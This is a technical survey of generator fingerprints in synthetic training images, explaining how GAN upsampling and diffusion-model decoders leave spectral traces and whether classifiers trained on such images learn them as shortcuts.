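# Generator fingerprints in synthetic training images, and whether vision models learn them as shortcuts

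## What a generator fingerprint is and when it becomes a shortcut

A generator fingerprint is a regular statistical trace that an image generator leaves in its output, whatever the picture shows. In *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024) trained a classifier to tell genuine product-security labels from counterfeit ones, using generated images for the genuine class and real photographs for the counterfeit class. When the generated images came from one of their two generators, the classifier classified nearly every real test photograph as counterfeit. They concluded that it had learned to tell generated images from real ones.

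Developers train on generated images because real ones are slow to collect, expensive to label and sometimes too private to share. Here, "downstream models" means the classifiers, object detectors and robot policies trained this way, as distinct from synthetic-image detectors, whose task is to spot generated images. Synthetic-image detectors are supposed to pick up fingerprints, but the same sensitivity can be a fault in a downstream model.

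### How generators make images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives either a real photograph or a generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) repeats the inventors' comparison of the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z. After training, only the generator is used. In convolutional GANs, the generator starts from a small grid of values and enlarges it layer by layer to the size of the picture. This enlarging step, called upsampling, is the source of the best-known GAN fingerprints.

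Training a generator against a discriminator may not remove every fingerprint, even though a discriminator that detected one would push the generator to drop it. Shirvani recounts a proof by Arjovsky and colleagues that real and generated images occupy thin regions of the space of all possible images, with almost no overlap between them, so a nearly perfect discriminator exists.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to give x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a runs from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network takes x as input and predicts ε, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts. Early versions needed about a thousand steps or more, but later sampling methods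 skip most of them. Many recent systems use a related method called rectified flow, in which the network learns the direction of a straight line from noise to image and can generate an image in fewer steps.

Running all those steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore ran the process in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the diffusion model learns to produce latents. A second network, the latent decoder, then turns a finished latent into pixels in a single pass. In one common set-up, a 256 × 256 colour image (196,608 numbers) becomes a 32 × 32 × 4 latent (4,096 numbers). The latent is 48 times smaller than the image, so the decoder has to supply the fine detail it cannot hold.

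Rombach and colleagues trained the decoder partly with a discriminator that judges small patches, so a latent diffusion model ends in a component built much like a GAN generator. They also point out that one trained encoder and decoder can serve many diffusion models. Images from different models may therefore share whatever trace the decoder leaves. Experimenters can also add the decoder's fingerprint to a real photograph, while keeping its content, by passing the photograph through the encoder and straight back through the decoder.

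### Stripes, spectra and the power law of natural images

Most work on fingerprints describes images by their frequencies. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped sine-wave patterns. Each pattern has a spatial frequency (how many light-dark cycles fit into a given width), an orientation, an amplitude (how strong the contrast is) and a phase (where the stripes sit). Broad shading lies at low frequencies, and sharp edges and fine texture need high ones. The power spectrum is the squared amplitude at each frequency, often averaged over all orientations.

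The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate between light and dark from one column to the next, completing one cycle every two pixels. This limit is called the Nyquist frequency. In an image 256 pixels wide, it is 128 cycles across the width.

In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls with frequency f roughly as f^−α, which is a straight line on log-log axes. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives average values of α between 0.8 and 1.5, with a peak at 1.2. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) gives an exponent of about 2 for power, which is amplitude squared, so α is about 1. It reports slight differences between natural and man-made surroundings and between land and water. At α = 1.2, a tenfold increase in frequency reduces amplitude about 16-fold and power about 250-fold. Photographs therefore have little power near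 the Nyquist frequency, and a weak repeating pattern there can stand out in the spectrum while remaining invisible in the picture.

The exponent is only a rough yardstick. The aesthetics toolbox includes three published ways of measuring the slope, and on 1,000 photographs their results correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86. Mammograms also follow a power law, but typically a steeper one. It is safer to compare generated images with real images of the same subject, processed in the same way, and this is how Wimmer and colleagues define a fingerprint. They take n generated images Sᵢ and n real images Rᵢ of one class, with n = 5,000, and compute at every frequency

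FP = (1/n) Σ log |F(Sᵢ)| − (1/n) Σ log |F(Rᵢ)|

where F is the Fourier transform. Averaging over thousands of pictures evens out what any single one depicts and leaves what they have in common. A generator without a fingerprint would score close to zero everywhere. The converse is less certain, because the measure also registers differences unconnected with the generator, for instance if someone resized or compressed one of the two sets.

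### The traces in real photographs

Real photographs have regular traces of their own. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity to light, which puts the same faint noise pattern into every picture the camera takes. Most sensors measure only one of three colours at each pixel, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so nearby values depend on each other in a repeating pattern. JPEG compression then divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and rounds off much of the fine detail in each.

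Vision models pick up such traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal features of image-recognition networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier could identify how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, and some properties of the camera and its settings, well above chance. They attribute this to the traces being correlated with content. For example, in a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

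Synthetic-image detectors can also learn to treat traces of processing as signs that an image is real. *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (2024), citing earlier work, reports that datasets for training these detectors often store real images as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files, which compress without loss. *Stay-Positive* (2025) describes detectors that had learned to associate WEBP compression artifacts with real images.

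Camera images therefore differ in two ways from the generated images a downstream model was trained on. They lack the generator's fingerprint, and they contain traces of sensor, colour interpolation and compression that the training images may never have had. Either difference could make the model perform worse, and removing the fingerprint from the training images would address only the first.

### When a fingerprint becomes a shortcut

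Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on systematically different data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. They also cite a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

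"Shortcut" has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Here it means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. For a robot policy, the label is an action or a task, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the idea to policies that follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of the spoken or written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training but adds none in deployment. Taken literally, this definition excludes some obvious cases. If the visible content fully determines the label, a fingerprint can add no information, yet a network may still learn the fingerprint because it is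 easier to extract.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it alone gives the right label), its availability (how easily a model can extract it) and a model's reliance on it. In the paper's artificial datasets, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, but networks with nonlinear layers could still rely more on a less predictive feature if its signal was much stronger. Deeper networks did this more. In a version with pictures, where a coloured circle and a coloured square each partly predicted the class, a standard image classifier relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. Generator fingerprints usually cover the whole image but are very faint, so experiments are needed to find out how available they are to a given network.

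A fingerprint acts as a shortcut only when four conditions hold together:

- The fingerprint is present in training images.
- It predicts the label in the training set.
- The trained model uses it.
- Where the model is deployed, the fingerprint is absent, or present without carrying information about the label.

A power spectrum or a synthetic-image detector can show that a fingerprint is present. Whether it predicts the label depends on how the dataset was assembled, and counting the real and generated images in each class is often enough to find out. It is harder to show that a model uses the fingerprint. The direct test is to add or remove the fingerprint, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and measure the model's reliance on it by how much the output changes. Poor accuracy on real photographs is weaker evidence, because generated training sets have other faults. For example, *When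 Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer text-to-image models produce a narrower range of pictures than real data contain. A shortcut can go unnoticed until deployment because using it improves accuracy on a test set with the same mixture of real and generated images as the training set.

Stojnić and colleagues used compression traces as a stand-in for fingerprints to separate the effect of a trace being present from the effect of it predicting the class. They recompressed every ImageNet training image with one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how closely the setting followed the class. When they assigned settings at random, the traces did not predict the class, and the trained network's features predicted the setting little better than chance. As they tied settings more closely to classes, the features predicted the setting more accurately. With strong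 ties, accuracy dropped on ordinary test images and rose on test images recompressed to match the training pairing, which shows that the network had come to use the trace.

This experiment does not reproduce the case where one generator makes every training image. The fingerprint is then the same for all labels, so it predicts none of them and cannot help the network reduce its training error. By the definition above, it is not a shortcut, but it can still do harm. Training on images whose compression varies at random pushes a network to become insensitive to compression. If every training image carries the fingerprint, there is no similar pressure to ignore it, and the network's features may behave differently on camera images. This is an ordinary distribution shift, because the inputs change between training and use while the relation between content and label stays the same.

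In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that where real images fall outside the region that generated images cover, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be close to optimal on generated images and close to the worst possible on real ones. No test on generated images would reveal this failure. They built such a classifier on purpose by training on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. It misclassified 99.25% of real images but at most 0.5% of generated ones. Ordinary training gave much better results. Across 90 network designs trained only on generated images, those that made fewer errors on generated test images also tended to make fewer on real ones. This suggests that ordinary training does not steer networks towards the failure that the theorem allows.

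### Three training arrangements

The provenance of an image or a region of it is whether it is real or generated, and if generated, by which generator. How provenance is distributed over the training data determines which of these problems can arise.

In some datasets, the share of generated images differs between classes, so the fingerprint helps predict the label. The security-label classifier is the extreme case, with one class generated and the other real. A milder imbalance can arise when a developer tries to correct a bias in the dataset. If most photographs of big dogs were taken indoors, for example, the developer might add generated images of big dogs outdoors. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) warn in *From Fake to Real* that this introduces a new bias, because the combination of class and setting is now correlated with being generated.

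In other datasets, a single image contains both real and generated content. For example, a developer may insert a generated pedestrian into a real street photograph and train an object detector to find it. Only the pedestrian then has a fingerprint, so the fingerprint predicts the pedestrian's location, even if every photograph in the dataset was edited in the same way.

Finally, all training images may be generated. Adamkiewicz and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers only on the output of a text-to-image model and tested them on real photographs. If a single generator produces the images for all classes, this is plain distribution shift. But if a separate generator is trained for each class, each may leave a slightly different trace, and the fingerprint could again predict the label.

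## How upsampling in GANs leaves periodic patterns

A convolutional GAN usually upsamples by doubling the width and height of its grid several times. Each doubling creates positions that have no values in the smaller grid. The network fills these gaps in a way that leaves a regular pattern in the output, and a short calculation gives the pattern's possible frequencies.

### Inserting zeros copies the spectrum

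One way to double a grid is to put a zero after every value and let a filter smooth the result. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, worked out the effect of the zeros for a single row of values. Take a row x of N values. Its discrete Fourier transform is

X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

where X[k] gives the amplitude and phase of the wave that completes k cycles across the row. Inserting zeros gives a row y of 2N values, with y[2n] = x[n] and y[2n + 1] = 0. The zeros contribute nothing to the transform of y, so only the terms at positions 2n remain:

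Y[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πi·k(2n)/(2N)) = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πi·kn/N)

The factors of 2 cancel, which leaves the formula for X[k]. But k now runs from 0 to 2N − 1, twice as far as before. Adding N to k multiplies each term by e^(−2πi·n), which equals 1 for every whole number n, so the values repeat after N steps:

Y[k] = X[k mod N]

The doubled row therefore contains the old spectrum twice. In a row of 2N real values, the indices k and 2N − k represent the same frequency, so the upper half of the frequency range holds a mirror image of the lower half. Broad shading, which has the most power in a photograph, reappears next to the Nyquist frequency, where photographs have very little power.

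A flat row is the simplest example of this. The row [1, 1, 1, 1] has the spectrum [4, 0, 0, 0], where the 4 is the sum of the values. After zero insertion, the row is [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0] and its spectrum is [4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0]. The new peak at k = 4 is a wave with four cycles in eight values, or one cycle every two values, which is the Nyquist frequency. This wave is the one-dimensional version of a checkerboard. In two dimensions, zero insertion turns a flat grey picture into a lattice of isolated dots and adds peaks to its spectrum at the Nyquist frequency horizontally, vertically and in both directions at once.

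### Filling the gaps by interpolation

Nearest-neighbour enlargement writes each value twice instead of following it with a zero. This is the same as inserting zeros and then adding to each value the one on its left. Shifting a row by one place multiplies its transform by e^(−πi·k/N), so the copied spectrum Y[k] acquires a factor of size

|1 + e^(−πi·k/N)| = 2|cos(πk/2N)|

The factor is 2 at k = 0 and falls to zero at the Nyquist frequency, k = N. In the example, the false peak disappears and the peak at k = 0 grows from 4 to 8, the correct value for a row of eight ones.

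Other copies are weakened but not removed. The row [1, 0, −1, 0] holds a single wave and has the spectrum [0, 2, 0, 2]. Zero insertion turns this spectrum into [0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2], which has the true wave at k = 1 and an equally strong false one at k = 3, each with its mirror entry. Nearest-neighbour enlargement multiplies the true wave by 1.85 and the false one by 0.77, so the false wave has 41% of the true one's amplitude. It appears in the pixels as the steps in [1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0]. The enlargement also weakens genuine detail, and the finest pattern the small grid could hold, at k = N/2, drops to 71% of its former strength relative to broad shading.

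Bilinear enlargement fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, which gives a factor of 2cos²(πk/2N). This reduces the false wave to 17% of the true one, but it also halves the strength of the finest genuine detail. Simple smoothing filters like this can remove more of the copies only by blurring the image more.

These leftover copies also appear in trained networks. *dCoNNear* (2025) compares upsampling methods in neural networks for audio processing. Networks trained with nearest-neighbour upsampling had extra peaks in their response to a 1-kHz tone, but no obvious ones in their response to a step in the signal level. For images, *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) reports replicated frequency patterns from interpolation and two learned methods, all tested in the same image-enlarging network.

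### Transposed convolution and checkerboards

Many GANs, including the widely used DCGAN and CycleGAN, enlarge their grids by transposed convolution. This operation inserts zeros and then applies a filter, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. These weights are learned during training, whereas interpolation uses fixed weights. Training could in principle produce a filter that interpolates, but the operation doesn't guarantee it.

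*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes deconvolution as using each value in a small grid to paint a patch of a larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap at every other pixel. With all three weights equal to 1, a row of 1s comes out as alternating 1s and 2s. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which produces a visible checkerboard.

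Patches four pixels wide overlap evenly, so equal weights leave a flat row flat, but learned weights are rarely equal. The alternation disappears only if the weights on even positions have the same total as those on odd positions. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learned filters that produced similar, though milder, patterns. They point out that avoiding the patterns completely would rule out many filters the network could use. Balanced totals remove only the copy of the constant level. The filter would also have to suppress the copies of other frequencies, which fill a whole band.

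They also trained GANs that differed in how many layers used transposed convolution. The other layers used nearest-neighbour enlargement and an ordinary filter. Transposed convolution in the last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. Using it in just the last layer left only the two-pixel pattern, and removing it left no visible pattern. Untrained generators with random weights showed the same differences, so the patterns do not originate in adversarial training. The comparison was by eye, so it would have missed fainter patterns.

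### Two doublings and the spots at 1/4 and 3/4

A second doubling changes the frequency of the pattern that the first one created. If the first doubling leaves a wave that repeats every two values, the second spreads those values apart, so the wave repeats every four. This puts it a quarter of the way along the spectrum, with a copy at three quarters. For example, [1, 1] becomes [1, 0, 1, 0] and then [1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], whose spectrum is [2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0]. Counting from 0, the peaks at positions 2 and 6 come from the first doubling, and the peak at position 4, the Nyquist frequency, comes from the second.

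Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at 1/4 and 3/4 of the width and height in the spectrum of a face from a generator with two upsampling steps. To test whether the fingerprint depends on the upsampling method, they trained versions of CycleGAN with either transposed convolution or nearest-neighbour enlargement. CycleGAN turns pictures of one category into another. A synthetic-image detector trained on spectra from the transposed-convolution version scored 93.1% on new images from that version but only 54.0%, close to guessing, on images from the nearest-neighbour version. A detector trained on the nearest-neighbour version scored 97.5% on images from that version and 89.4% on images from the transposed-convolution version.

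In another experiment, they trained a generator of the same design only to reproduce its input, so passing real photographs through it added the fingerprint. A detector trained only on varied photographs and their reproductions averaged 92.3% on CycleGAN's images, although it had never seen any. The generator's structure can evidently produce much of the fingerprint without CycleGAN's task or weights.

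*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes the peaks left by stacked transposed convolutions in music generators as determined by the architecture alone. For images, however, Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) note in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* that GANs with the same architecture leave different fingerprints if trained on different data. The two observations are compatible if the number and size of the upsampling steps determine where copies of the spectrum can appear, and the learned filters determine how much of each copy remains.

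### Experiments that changed the upsampling step

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, studied one upsampling step in isolation. They shrank real images to half size and trained a small network to restore them, using squared pixel error as the loss. Transposed convolution added much high-frequency power, whereas interpolation followed by a learned filter left too little.

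They then added a spectral loss, which penalizes departures from the average power spectrum of real images. One layer of 3 × 3 filters could not correct the spectrum even when this loss had a high weight, and neither could three such layers. Three layers of 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced the error. Combining the spectral loss with these larger filters also brought the spectra of four GANs trained on celebrity faces close to those of real photographs.

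Durall and colleagues concluded that the distortion did not depend on the architecture and that all existing approaches to generating training data were "fundamentally flawed". But all four GANs they tested used transposed convolution, and an error in the spectrum alone does not show that a model trained on the images performs worse.

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested interpolation inside a full GAN by training three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms. One version only copied each value to its neighbours. The other two copied and then blurred, one with the weights 1, 2, 1 (which they call bilinear) and the other with the wider 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. In the formula for nearest-neighbour enlargement, the blur raises the cosine from the first power to the third with the narrower weights and to the fifth with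 the wider ones.

The spectra, averaged over 10,000 images, became smoother as the blur widened. A linear classifier using the frequencies told generated from real images with 98.24% accuracy for plain copying, 85.96% for the narrower blur and 84.20% for the wider one. The wider blur therefore made the images only slightly harder to detect than the narrower one did, and the classifier's largest weights still formed a grid. A small nonlinear network separated all three versions from real images perfectly, so the fingerprint was still detectable even though better interpolation had made it fainter.

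Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, changed only the last upsampling step. They reasoned that earlier layers work at lower resolutions, which cannot represent the highest frequencies of the final image, so the excess at those frequencies should come mainly from the last step. They trained three GANs with different loss functions (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) on faces at 128 × 128 pixels. They replaced the final transposed convolution with zero insertion, nearest-neighbour or bilinear enlargement, and varied the size and number of filters. They ran 39 experiments, including those with the unmodified GANs.

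Every version with zero insertion had too much power at the highest frequencies, even with 7 × 7 filters or three layers of 5 × 5 filters. Of the 24 versions with interpolation, 22 did not have this excess, and image quality stayed comparable. The study also tested an existing synthetic-image detector that uses only the shape of the spectrum's high-frequency end and was trained on the unmodified GANs. The table gives the share of generated images the detector recognised when the last step had a single layer of 5 × 5 filters.

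| Last enlargement step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion | 84.8% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Bilinear | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Photographs of bedrooms gave much the same result. StarGAN, which edits faces, was a partial exception at 256 × 256 pixels, where bilinear enlargement removed the excess but nearest-neighbour enlargement did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not explain the difference. They argue that the excess is not inherent to convolutional generators, which one counterexample is enough to show, and they do not claim that changing the last step always removes it.

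Their result does not show that the fingerprint was gone. They judged the curves by eye after averaging the spectrum over all directions, which dilutes isolated peaks. The detector had also never been trained on images from the modified generators. Frank and colleagues trained a new classifier for each upsampling method and found that a trace remained.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues also question how much the spectral loss contributed to Durall and colleagues' correction. They report that the published code combined that loss with nearest-neighbour upsampling and three layers of 5 × 5 filters, and that this architecture could match real spectra without the loss, although they name DCGAN as an exception.

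### The part played by the discriminator

In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested the generator and the discriminator separately to investigate why training so often leaves the copies in place if larger filters can remove them.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the generator by training it to reproduce one fixed image from each of ten random codes, using squared pixel error instead of a discriminator. The images were either faces or artificial patterns with two equally strong peaks in their spectra, one at low and one at high frequency. Generators with bilinear upsampling had difficulty reproducing the high-frequency peak throughout training. Those with zero insertion learned both peaks at about the same speed but added a false peak at the highest frequency. Adding a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum removed the false peak, even though the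 network still inserted zeros.

The logarithm matters because squared error depends on absolute size. If a fine pattern has one sixteenth of the amplitude of a coarse one, leaving it out adds only as much squared error as getting the coarse pattern's amplitude wrong by about 6%. A loss on the logarithm penalises relative errors, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones.

To test the discriminator, they removed the generator and used the discriminator's training signal to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. With the artificial patterns, this signal corrected the low and high peaks at about the same pace. It was much less effective at frequencies with little power, whether high or low. In photographs the highest frequencies are also the weakest, so a discriminator may appear insensitive to high frequencies when the difficulty is their low power. All the usual ways of shrinking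 images inside the discriminator also introduced errors into the training signal. Odena and colleagues had seen a related effect when a discriminator that skipped every other position in its first layer caused strong two-pixel patterns in the generator's output.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed the high-frequency excess by changing the upsampling while keeping the discriminator fixed. Schwarz and colleagues kept zero insertion and removed the false peak by changing the loss. Together, these results suggest that the upsampling method determines which pattern a generator tends to produce, and that the training signal determines how much of it the learned filters correct. At least one of the results conflicts with the claim that convolutional generators cannot match real spectra, and the same is true of the claim that upsampling alone causes the mismatch.

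Correcting the training signal has proved difficult. Frank and colleagues tried a frequency-based penalty and a second discriminator that took frequencies as input, but these either had no effect or made training collapse. Schwarz and colleagues had more success with an extra discriminator that received the averaged spectrum. They tested it with a classifier that used only high frequencies to distinguish real images from generated ones. On cat pictures at 128 × 128 pixels, the extra discriminator reduced the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 62%, where 50% is chance. When they fine-tuned StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. On dogs it fell from 92% to 66%, but the images became less realistic by a standard measure.

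The high-frequency power in StyleGAN2's images is also hard to explain by zero insertion. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling, which should leave too little high-frequency power, yet its face images have a peak at the highest frequency. The peak was significant only when Schwarz and colleagues averaged the power across images before taking logarithms, which suggests that a minority of images with strong peaks contributed much of the peak in the average.

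Another possible source is the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's filters. A filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, but a nonlinear function can create new ones. Squaring the wave cos(kt), for example, gives ½ + ½cos(2kt), which contains a wave of twice the frequency. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an upturn at the very end of the spectrum in GANs and several other kinds of generator, including some whose last upsampling step inserts no zeros. Removing the nonlinearity from the activation functions in a latent decoder almost eliminated the upturn, and replacing the trained weights with random ones substantially weakened it. But removing the nonlinearity also changes the input to every later layer, so the test does not establish that the new frequencies cause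 the upturn, or show how much they contribute to StyleGAN2's peak.

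## How diffusion models and their decoders leave traces

Two networks in a latent diffusion model can leave a fingerprint. The denoiser, which predicts the noise, may produce latents whose statistics differ from those of real images. The latent decoder upsamples the finished latent, so it can leave periodic patterns much as a GAN does. Pixel-space diffusion models denoise the image itself and have no latent decoder, so researchers can use them to study the denoiser alone.

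### Why denoising can lose fine detail

The denoiser receives a mixture of the image x₀ and noise ε, x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε. The noise has equal power at all frequencies, whereas a photograph has little power in fine texture. Even a little noise therefore hides the finest detail, while coarse structure stays visible until a is close to 0. During generation, the model forms the layout early and adds fine texture in the last steps.

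The denoiser minimises squared error, so its best prediction is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Averaging cancels any detail that differs among them. A rough estimate of this loss treats the image and noise as Gaussian. If the image has power P at some frequency and the noise ε has power 1, the signal-to-noise ratio in x is r = aP/(1 − a), and the average keeps a fraction r/(1 + r) of the image's power at that frequency. If r is 100 for a coarse pattern and power falls as the inverse square of frequency, r is 1 for a pattern ten times finer and 0.01 for one a hundred times finer. The prediction then keeps 99%, 50% and 1% of their power, respectively.

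This loss applies to a single prediction. A sampler makes many predictions, removing a little noise after each, and can add finer detail as the noise decreases. With perfect predictions and enough small steps, the finished images would have the right power at every frequency. A shortage of fine detail therefore suggests inaccurate predictions at low noise levels, or too few steps.

Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, attribute the shortage to the way training weights the noise levels. The loss is a sum over steps t of w(t) times the squared error at that step. Deriving the loss from the likelihood of the training images gives, for one common choice of sampling noise,

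w(t) = β / (2(1 − β)(1 − a))

where β is the variance of the fresh noise that step t adds. In DDPM, an early and influential diffusion model, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so w(t) is about 0.5 at the lowest noise level and 0.01 at the highest. Training with these weights is difficult, and DDPM sets w(t) to 1 throughout. Compared with the noisiest step, the step that finishes the fine texture then counts about 50 times less than the derivation would have it count. It is also a hard step to learn. When Ricker and colleagues measured the error of ADM, a later pixel-space model, it was largest at the lowest noise levels, where the network has to separate a trace of noise from real texture.

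They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is indirect. ADM and a related model, IDDPM, add a small amount of the likelihood-based loss to DDPM's loss. Their spectra were closer than DDPM's to that of real images, but the models also differ in other ways. They also tracked ADM's spectrum through the 1,000 denoising steps. It was closest to the real one about ten steps before the end, after which the model removed too much high-frequency power. Images at that point still contain visible noise, so some of the match came from leftover noise rather than texture.

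In a more recent experiment, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the training loss of DeCo, a model that generates 512 × 512 images in pixel space. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* reports that power in DeCo's images fell with frequency at an exponent of 2.59, compared with about 2.19 in real photographs, which means an extra 2.5-fold drop in power over a tenfold increase in frequency. When they continued training with an added discriminator, the exponent fell to 2.24. The network design and the sampler stayed the same, and the comparison model had the same amount of extra training without a discriminator. The shortage of high-frequency power therefore depends on the training objective and is not built into pixel-space denoising.

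A matching exponent doesn't guarantee realistic images. Lin and colleagues also applied an ordinary sharpening filter to DeCo's output, tuned to match the high-frequency power the discriminator had produced. Sharpening lowered a standard measure of distance from real photographs only from 33.3 to 32.3, while the discriminator lowered it to 28.6.

### Grids in some diffusion models but not others

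Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on bedroom photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each model. Every GAN's spectrum showed a regular grid. The four pixel-space diffusion models (DDPM, IDDPM, ADM and PNDM) showed almost no grid, but had too little power towards the high end of the spectrum. Latent Diffusion, the model of Rombach and colleagues, had a clearly visible grid, though fainter than the GANs', and an upturn at the highest frequencies.

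Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*. They found that diffusion models also leave visible peaks in the Fourier spectrum, and that every generator they examined left artifacts. Their clearest examples were latent models. Two versions of Latent Diffusion whose decoders enlarge the latent fourfold had peaks at multiples of 1/4 of the sampling frequency, and a third with an eightfold decoder had them at multiples of 1/8. Peaks are expected at these positions after two and three doublings, respectively.

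In an earlier paper, *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, the same group (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) tested some of the models that Ricker and colleagues studied. They removed the visible content of 1,000 images per generator with a denoising filter, averaged what was left and took the Fourier transform of the average. The table compares their results with those of Ricker and colleagues, who averaged the strength of the individual images' spectra.

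| Generator | Network that produces the pixels | Averaged spectra | Averaged residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, IDDPM, PNDM | Denoiser | Almost no grid | Not tested |
| ADM | Denoiser | Almost no grid | Weak peaks |
| DALL·E 2 | Denoiser | Not tested | Weak peaks |
| GLIDE | Denoiser | Not tested | Strong peaks |
| Latent Diffusion | Latent decoder | Clear grid | Strong peaks |
| Stable Diffusion | Latent decoder | Very faint grid | Strong peaks |

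The two groups agree on ADM and Latent Diffusion. Their results for Stable Diffusion differ in strength, possibly because of their methods. Averaging 1,000 images before computing the spectrum preserves a pattern that sits at the same pixels in every image and shrinks unrelated texture by a factor of about 32. If each image's spectrum is computed before averaging, the texture does not cancel and can hide a faint pattern. GLIDE has no latent decoder but also leaves strong peaks. Enlargement alone does not explain them, because GLIDE and DALL·E 2 both generate a small image and enlarge it with another diffusion model, yet DALL·E 2's peaks are weak.

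Generated images also differ from real ones in ways other than spectral peaks. In their 2023 paper, Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's images with the photographs used to train it. The spectra of the real images closely followed a power law between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel. Most generated images departed from it, usually with less power at intermediate frequencies. The generators also reproduced detail along the diagonals poorly. Real and generated spectra matched best for a collection of faces that had already lost some fine detail through interpolation.

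Some traces come from the training data. The bedroom photographs had all been JPEG-compressed, and both ADM and Latent Diffusion reproduced the compression's 8 × 8 block pattern in the bedroom images they generated. They did not reproduce it when trained on ImageNet, where the pattern is barely visible. A decoder that upsamples eightfold also leaves a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, so the spacing alone does not show whether the pattern came from the training data or the decoder.

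The sampler and the image size also affect the spectrum. In an experiment with bedroom images, Ricker and colleagues found that ADM's shortage of high-frequency power shrank as they used more denoising steps. On ImageNet, ADM's images had too much high-frequency power. They suggest this may be because those images were made with 250 steps instead of 1,000, but fewer steps reduced high-frequency power in the bedroom experiment. Image size matters because frequencies in cycles per pixel are measured against the pixel grid, not the scene. A texture that repeats every four pixels in a 256-pixel image repeats every eight in a 512-pixel image of the same view, so results at one size may not apply to another.

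### What the latent decoder removes and adds

Passing a real photograph through the encoder and straight back through the decoder, called a round trip, changes the photograph because the latent is too small to record everything. Two photographs of a motionless scene, shot moments apart, differ only in their sensor noise. The encoder has little room to record that noise, so the two photographs have nearly the same latent. The decoder therefore produces nearly the same picture for both, and that picture cannot contain the noise of either.

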